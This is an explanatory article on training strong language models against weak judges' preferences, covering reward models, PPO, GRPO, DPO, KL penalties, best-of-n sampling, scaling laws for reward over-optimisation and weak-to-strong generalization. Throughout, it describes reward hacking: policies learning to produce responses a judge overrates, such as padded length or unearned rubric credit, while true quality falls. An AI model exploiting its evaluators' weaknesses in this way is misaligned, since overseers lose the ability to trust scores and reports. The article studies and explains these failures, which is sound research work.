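# Over-optimising a strong model against weak judges' preferences, and the conservative objectives that limit it

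## What does it mean to train a strong model on a weak judge's preferences?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after a round of fine-tuning on example answers. The judgements can come from people but often come from another model. That model is a weak judge if it is less capable than the model in training, or less reliable than the human opinion or correct answer it stands in for. Researchers call the model in training the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

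Training a strong model on a weak judge's preferences raises the probability of responses the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A capable model can therefore learn to produce responses that get high scores without being good. Most of the proposed defences limit either how much training relies on the judge's scores or how far the model moves from its starting point.

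### From a pair of responses to a label

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and a judge labels the pair by marking one response as preferred. For example, the prompt might be "What is 17 × 24?" Response A is "408", which is correct. Response B works through the multiplication in five tidy lines but arrives at 398.

Judges come in two main forms. A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions to compare two responses. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known prompt of this kind. Its instructions are to be impartial, disregard the length and order of the responses, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a verdict for response A, response B or a tie.

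Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item wins a comparison:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(score a − score b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.9, the difference is 1.1 and the probability that A wins is 0.75. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

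The same formula trains the reward model. For each pair a person has labelled, the loss (the quantity training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the person chose A. If the person chose B, it is 1.39, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used this recipe with very small judges in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained models of 125 million and 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 30% of a set of human-labelled pairs. Each small model then scored both responses in the remaining pairs, and they labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. The label records the order of the scores but not the probability, so the multiplication pair enters the dataset as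 "A preferred", just as it would with a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

### Reinforcement learning against the judge's scores

A judge can score fresh responses during training. The policy writes a response, the judge scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is reinforcement learning, and the score it maximises is the proxy reward. Most experiments on weak judges use one of two algorithms.

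*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second network, the value model, predicts each result, and the advantage is the actual result minus the prediction. A positive advantage makes the policy's choice more probable. PPO also limits each update. Once the new probability of a choice with a positive advantage exceeds the old one by a set proportion, typically 20%, the objective goes flat and no longer favours raising it further. The limit was introduced because repeated updates on the same samples tended to wreck the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without any limit. However, the limit applies to each update separately, so many small updates can still change the policy a great deal.

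*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and GRPO uses the group's average score as the expected result. Each response's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four responses with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1.

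That division matters when the judge is weak because, as Lambert points out, it enlarges the advantages for prompts on which the scores hardly differ. Suppose a judge scores four responses at 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. The last one gets an advantage of about +1.7, larger than any in the previous example, although the gap of 0.02 may just be noise in the judge's scores.

### KL divergence and the reference model

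Both algorithms normally include a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement. It is the average, over all responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability, with each response weighted by the policy's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

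Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the policy always gives a response that had a probability of 0.001 under the reference model, the divergence is 6.9 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates that drawing 1,000 responses and keeping the one with the highest score produces a divergence of about 6 nats. The divergence measures only how much the policy has changed, so a policy that has moved several nats may be better, worse or merely different.

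With the penalty, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a number the developer sets. A high β keeps the policy close to the model it started from. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses to the kinds that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss.

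### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the subject of that 2023 paper, trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts from the penalised objective above, which has an exact solution. Under the best policy, the probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

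Turned around, the same equation expresses the score in terms of the policy. A response's score equals β times its gain in log-probability over the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. What remains is the margin:

margin = β × (gain of the preferred response − gain of the rejected response)

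loss = −ln sigmoid(margin)

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the preferred response's log-probability by 3 nats and lowers the rejected one's by 5. With β at 0.1, the margin is now 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. The loss gradient for that pair is scaled by sigmoid(−margin), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. This factor keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the loss sets no upper limit on the margin.

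β plays the same part here as in reinforcement learning. At 0.1, a margin of 0.8 requires a difference of 8 nats between the two gains; at 0.5, a difference of 1.6 nats is enough. A high β therefore satisfies the labels with less movement. The margin is also purely relative. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and simply lowers the rejected one further.

The DPO loss includes no check on whether a label is correct. If tidy working misleads the judge into preferring response B, DPO raises the probability of 398 relative to 408 as strongly as it would have lowered it if the label were reversed.

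Ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning expose a policy to the judge's errors differently. In ordinary DPO, the judge labels a fixed collection of responses once, before training, so its errors are limited to those responses. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps scoring the policy's latest responses, which may be unlike anything in the judge's own training data. Some methods fall between the two. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, had a strong model write several outputs for each input, scored them with a group of weak models, and made a DPO pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs.

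### Why use a weak judge at all?

The simplest reason to use a weak judge is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a large commercial model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which many of these experiments use, has roughly 170,000 pairs, so labelling all of it would cost at least $170,000 with people and less than $1,700 with a commercial model. Afzali and colleagues add that the pairs cost almost nothing to produce, because any language model can write two answers to a prompt. Labelling is therefore the main expense, and a judge with 125 million parameters is cheaper to run than a commercial model.

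Another reason is that many tasks have no answer that a program can check. In mathematics or programming, a developer can compare the result with a known answer or run a set of tests. Neither works for a request like Lambert's example of suggesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Developers increasingly handle such prompts with a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the prompt. The criteria here include "exactly five distinct artifacts", which is nearly mechanical to check, and whether the response conveys intrigue, which is a matter of opinion. A judge model still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion.

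A judge can also become outdated during training, because a reward model learns from responses collected earlier while the policy keeps improving. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Its remedy was to continue training the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

The longest-range reason, argued in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), is that people will themselves become weak judges once AI systems surpass them. The paper's example is a system that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, yet current methods would train the system on the reviewer's verdict.

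### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can run that experiment with people and superhuman systems yet, so Burns and colleagues built a small-scale, three-step version in which a weak model takes the place of the human.

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label a fresh set of examples. These weak labels contain the small model's mistakes.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
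3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Its performance is the ceiling.

They ran the experiment on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles and on the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, using models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

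PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling model despite training on weak labels. Students in these experiments usually fell in between. When the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is narrow, small changes in the student's test score have a large effect on PGR. If the gap is only two points, a half-point fluctuation moves the PGR by 0.25.

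On the ChatGPT data, the student is a reward model. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately it predicts preferences but did not train a policy against it, so the design leaves out part of the problem. They also give two reasons their set-up may be too easy. A future system will have learned a great deal about how people behave, so it may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a smaller model's errors. And today's pretraining data already includes human-level answers to these tasks, whereas future models' data will not include superhuman ones.

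### Random and systematic errors

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm its labels do. Two judges can each mislabel 100 pairs out of 1,000 but make different kinds of errors. One makes random errors, which can fall on any pair. The other favours long answers and makes systematic errors, all on pairs where it preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

The first judge's errors are unpredictable to the policy. In every kind of pair the policy can distinguish, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one, so training still pushes it in the right direction on average, though less strongly. The second judge mislabels every pair that contains a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The policy can distinguish these pairs from others, so it learns to write at length in those cases. Collecting more labels from the first judge helps because the errors average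 out, but more labels from the second judge reinforce the mistaken preference for length.

Model judges' errors tend to be systematic rather than random. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and model-generated data "low-noise and high-bias". He cites GPT-4, a common judge in earlier work, which is known to favour long responses and responses that resemble its own. Burns and colleagues likewise found that the mistakes in their weak labels depended on the example, which makes them much harder to correct for than evenly spread noise. They warn that a student model can reproduce systematic errors that are easy to learn.

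The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a reward model trained on randomly wrong labels can fit some of the noise. The fitted noise then becomes a fixed feature of the model's scores that a policy can find.

### The hidden gold standard

Training pushes the proxy reward up whether the responses are improving or the policy is learning the judge's weaknesses, so a developer cannot tell which is happening from the score alone. Experiments therefore need a gold standard, which is a better measure of quality used to evaluate the policy but not directly to train it. The gold standard can be correct answers, human raters or a stronger judge.

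Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while quality, as measured by the gold standard, falls. Judge exploitation occurs when the policy learns to produce responses that the judge accepts but that fail by the gold standard, whether or not quality rose earlier in training.

Gao and colleagues needed many measurements during each training run, and human raters would have been too expensive. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of responses to produce 100,000 labels. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained a policy against one of the small models. They tracked the policy's gold model scores but did not train it on them. The gold model always labelled the response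 it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors. Any error in a small model came from its limited size or limited data.

This arrangement makes measurement easy and exact, but the gold model's own faults count as quality by definition. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which may differ from how far it departs from what people want. Afzali and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they report how often a separate, pretrained reward model scores the trained policy's response above that of the same model before preference training. If that evaluator and the small judge both favour long answers, padding will count as an improvement.

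A hidden gold standard can also influence the researchers' choice of method. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they set aside their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks until the methods were settled.

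## Why do a judge's errors grow as a model is optimised against them?

Optimisation favours responses that the judge scores highly, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the judge overrates it. As training continues, the policy produces more overrated responses, so the judge's average error on the policy's responses grows, even though a frozen judge's error on any one response stays the same.

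Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of how optimisation increases a judge's errors. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters stay the same, but a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the judge favours, much as a longer training run does. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

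### Independent errors: less than promised, but still a gain

Suppose the judge's score is a response's true quality plus an error. Quality and error both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither depends on the other. Gao and colleagues prove a formula for this case:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The best of 10 responses has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate more than doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29, even though the judge hasn't changed.

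Quality has also more than doubled, though a perfect judge would have reached 3.24 with the same 1,000 responses. Selection by a noisier judge raises quality less. If the error's standard deviation is 2, only a fifth of the score is quality, and the response the judge scores highest out of 1,000 has an average quality of 1.45. Quality in this model keeps rising with n, however noisy the judge is.

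Gao and colleagues call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. They point out that quality could never fall if this were the only effect.

### One bad response in 1,000

Quality can fall when the judge's largest errors are on bad responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than all the others, perhaps because it contains a phrase the judge always rewards. Best-of-n picks such a response whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

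The table shows the normal case above with this flaw added. Quality and error have equal variances, and the bad responses have a quality of −3.

| n | Chance of picking a bad response | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 60 | 6% | 1.37 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 |

Quality peaks at about 60 samples. By 1,000 samples, the selected response is worse on average than one chosen at random, even though the judge's score has risen throughout.

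The flaw would barely show in an ordinary accuracy test. A thousand random pairs contain 2,000 responses, of which about two would be bad in this way, so the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Selecting the responses the judge prefers makes this rare error common.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case from 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set true quality equal to the judge's score except among the highest-scoring few per cent, where they made quality fall as the score rose. Under best-of-n, quality rose and then fell as n grew. Even when only the top 5% were misjudged, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onwards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall with real errors when it measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school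 mathematics problems with known answers.

An imperfect judge doesn't always produce this shape. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possibilities: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The size of a judge's errors matters less than whether they favour the wrong responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the responses perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true scores.

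### How far best-of-n moves from the starting point

To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers need its KL divergence from the reference model. The usual formula, with natural logarithms, is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ranking all possible responses by score gives a random response a rank u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), so the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old densities is log n + (n − 1) × log u. The average of log u over the chosen responses is −1/n, and substituting it gives log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats.

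The derivation assumes that the same response almost never appears twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. However many samples it draws, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the value when it always gives the better answer, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but multiple-choice answers don't.

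### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the rise and fall of quality systematically. They optimised a policy against each of their small reward models, with either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the hidden gold model's score. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's limit on each update constrained the policy. They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

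They found that the gold score depends in a regular way on d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty or appears in DPO.

Illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 give the following best-of-n curve.

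| d | KL (nats) | Approximate n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), or 2.5, where the height is α²/(4β), or 1.25. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The curve is flat near the top, so a developer who stops at 150 or 22,000 samples instead of 1,400 ends up only 0.05 below the peak.

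The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. All the gain is gone by about 148 nats.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. They chose it because it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't hold at the very start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

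The gold score peaked and then declined at much higher KL divergences under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. A divergence of 10 nats therefore means different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. The curves look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

These are averages over many prompts, and single prompts don't always follow the same pattern. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge, which suggests that the gold model makes mistakes too.

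### Reward-model size and data

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew. In those runs, a larger reward model therefore affected how soon and how steeply quality declined more than it affected the early gains. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later found an effect in the same direction when training alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million.

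More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score at all, whereas using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how high quality can peak. If responses are modelled as independent draws from a normal distribution, the most quality anyone could gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

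Two limits produce this result. With a KL budget of K nats, a policy can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K responses, and the best of that many normal draws is about √(2K) standard deviations above average. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about the quality of any others. The best of those 2M is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average, so a larger KL budget can't help beyond that point. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit slowly, because multiplying the achievable gain by 1.4 means squaring the number of comparisons.

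They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so that test can't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The square root of log M also fitted well after the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. But they optimised using best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses, and haven't yet tested the law by training a policy.

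### Does a larger policy over-optimise more?

Gao and colleagues saw no sign that a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy reward and gold score was nearly the same for both.

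Gao's result comes from two policy sizes, which is thin evidence for a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares it with earlier research in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. More recent experiments with language-model judges also disagree with each other. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to earn undeserved credit at similar rates. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that under judges that reason before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion one at around step 320. Gao's result is therefore best read as a finding about one type of judge and two policies.

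### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal example showed that independent errors don't necessarily make quality fall, so the decline in Gao's curves must have another cause, possibly the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example.

A judge's score can be treated as a response's quality plus the judge's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, both are typically large when the score is unusually high. If the error is heavy-tailed, an unusually high score is more likely to come from an extreme error alone. The judge therefore gives its very highest scores to responses of ordinary quality that it has greatly overrated.

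*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a judge's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses returns to what it was without selection as the score needed for selection rises. If the errors are independent but light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

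Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor warning sign. Suppose a response from the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by more than 10 by producing responses that score above 1,000 just 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. It can get the same gain by producing responses that score above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time, with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under heavy tails, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the reference model.

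They then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. Because random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02.

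### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed could not occur. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, as they do in the example of one bad response in 1,000. Features that raise the judge's score beyond what a response deserves may also make the response worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, including that a stronger search would have found heavy-tailed errors or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

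Errors whose size depends on a response's quality can do damage even when the judge is right on average at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a judge scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. Under strong selection, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses that the judge overrated, rather than to very good ones.

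In Gao and colleagues' explanation, which they call extremal Goodhart, the judge's error also depends on the quality of the response. A reward model learns from the responses the starting policy tends to write. If longer answers are better throughout that range, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards lengths where this is no longer true, and the judge's error increases as quality falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to this effect. They found that β gets smaller as reward models get larger, and take this as a sign that larger judges stay more accurate on unfamiliar responses.

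The theory is less settled than these explanations suggest. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent, and concluded that when both have light tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. They also constructed a case with heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation does occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly concludes that optimisation stays useful when quality has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to quality's.

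Results about tails mostly describe what happens as selection becomes extremely strong, but practical optimisation can do harm long before that. In the example of one bad response in 1,000, suppose the bad responses score exactly 10. An ordinary response will eventually beat them, since normally distributed scores have no upper limit, but that takes about a trillion samples, and quality is already below its starting level at 1,000 samples.

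### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimisation happens even in ordinary DPO, which has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit and no new responses for a judge to assess wrongly.

The experiments used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The training methods were DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same margin. Each was run with seven values of β. The gold standard was GPT-4, which compared the trained model's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 unseen posts.

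With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many runs peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Their decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so memorisation of repeated examples can't explain it. IPO was the least affected. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with a different model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

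Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data support a curve that rises and then falls, but don't show which formula is correct.

Model size mattered much more than in Gao's comparison of policies. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference under the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model was the least prone to over-optimisation. The two findings are easier to reconcile given that a DPO policy is also the reward model, because its gains in log-probability over the reference act as scores. Enlarging the policy therefore enlarges the judge, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger judges withstand optimisation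 better.

Smaller models also relied more on superficial features. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone explained far more of its gain in log-probability in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and more in policies that had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected responses. Length was not the only problem, because adding a correction for it to the DPO objective changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

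A judge's errors grow because the DPO loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses that no label covers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three possible responses and two labels that rank the first two responses in opposite orders. If the reference model gives these two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three responses achieve this, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which make the policy almost always give the response that no label covers.

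Real preference datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so they leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the lost probability has to go to other responses. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues trained a network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. All three methods they tested moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference data. A reward model makes out-of-distribution errors when it scores new responses, and here the corresponding errors are in the policy's own probabilities.

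## Does a strong model correct its weak teacher's errors or learn them?

A strong model (the student) trained on a fixed set of labels from a weak judge (the teacher) can correct the teacher's errors or learn them. The student may become more accurate than its labels because it already represents the task from pretraining, and the labels only need to indicate which task to perform. It may also learn the teacher's mistakes because it has the capacity to predict the teacher's labels. The outcome depends largely on how easily the student can predict the errors and how long it trains on them.

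### Errors the student can and can't predict

Suppose two teachers each label 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first makes its errors at random, so its labels are correct 60% of the time on every kind of question. A student trained on these labels minimises its loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6, so it is right every time if it picks the more probable answer. The second teacher is wrong about every question that contains a negation, and these make up 40% of the set. A student that fits this teacher's labels perfectly makes the same errors, so its accuracy is also 60%. If the ceiling is 100%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 1 with the first teacher and 0 with the second.

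Burns and colleagues tested both cases on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained simple linear classifiers as teachers and students on a language model's internal activations. The students could use more of the activations than the teachers, so a student could reproduce its teacher's answers exactly, and the students barely improved on their teachers. The researchers also took the correct labels and reversed enough of them at random to match the teachers' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

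They also made imitation trivial for full language models by adding a sentence with the teacher's verdict to every question. With ordinary training, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The student learned to copy the verdict, though it could have answered many of the questions better itself.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from limited fine-tuning data.

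Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of why pretraining matters. In their simplified model, the student has to find the correct direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the teacher's labels point in a slightly wrong direction. Let r be the student's distance from the correct direction. If pretraining has already brought the student close enough, the pull of training towards the correct direction is at least:

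μ × r² − φ × r

Here μ measures how steeply the true loss rises around the correct direction, and φ is the most that the teacher's bias can distort the average gradient. The expression is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, a student that starts at a distance of 0.5 is guaranteed to move closer only until it reaches 0.2. More labels from the same teacher don't help, because averaging over more data doesn't remove the teacher's bias. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing in this model, even from correct labels.

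Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to surpass their teachers only after enough pretraining, and the change was fairly abrupt.

### Language tasks compared with reward modelling

Burns and colleagues found that students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts on different tasks.

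| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most effective remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Auxiliary confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, and above 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra fine-tuning on the responses, without preference labels |

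Reward modelling, the task closest to preference training, had poor results even when the teacher and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. One possibility is that a pretrained model represents human preferences between chatbot responses less clearly than it represents, for example, the sentiment of a review. Consistent with this, the most effective remedy was to fine-tune the student, before training it on weak labels, to predict the text of all the responses in the comparison data, ignoring which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

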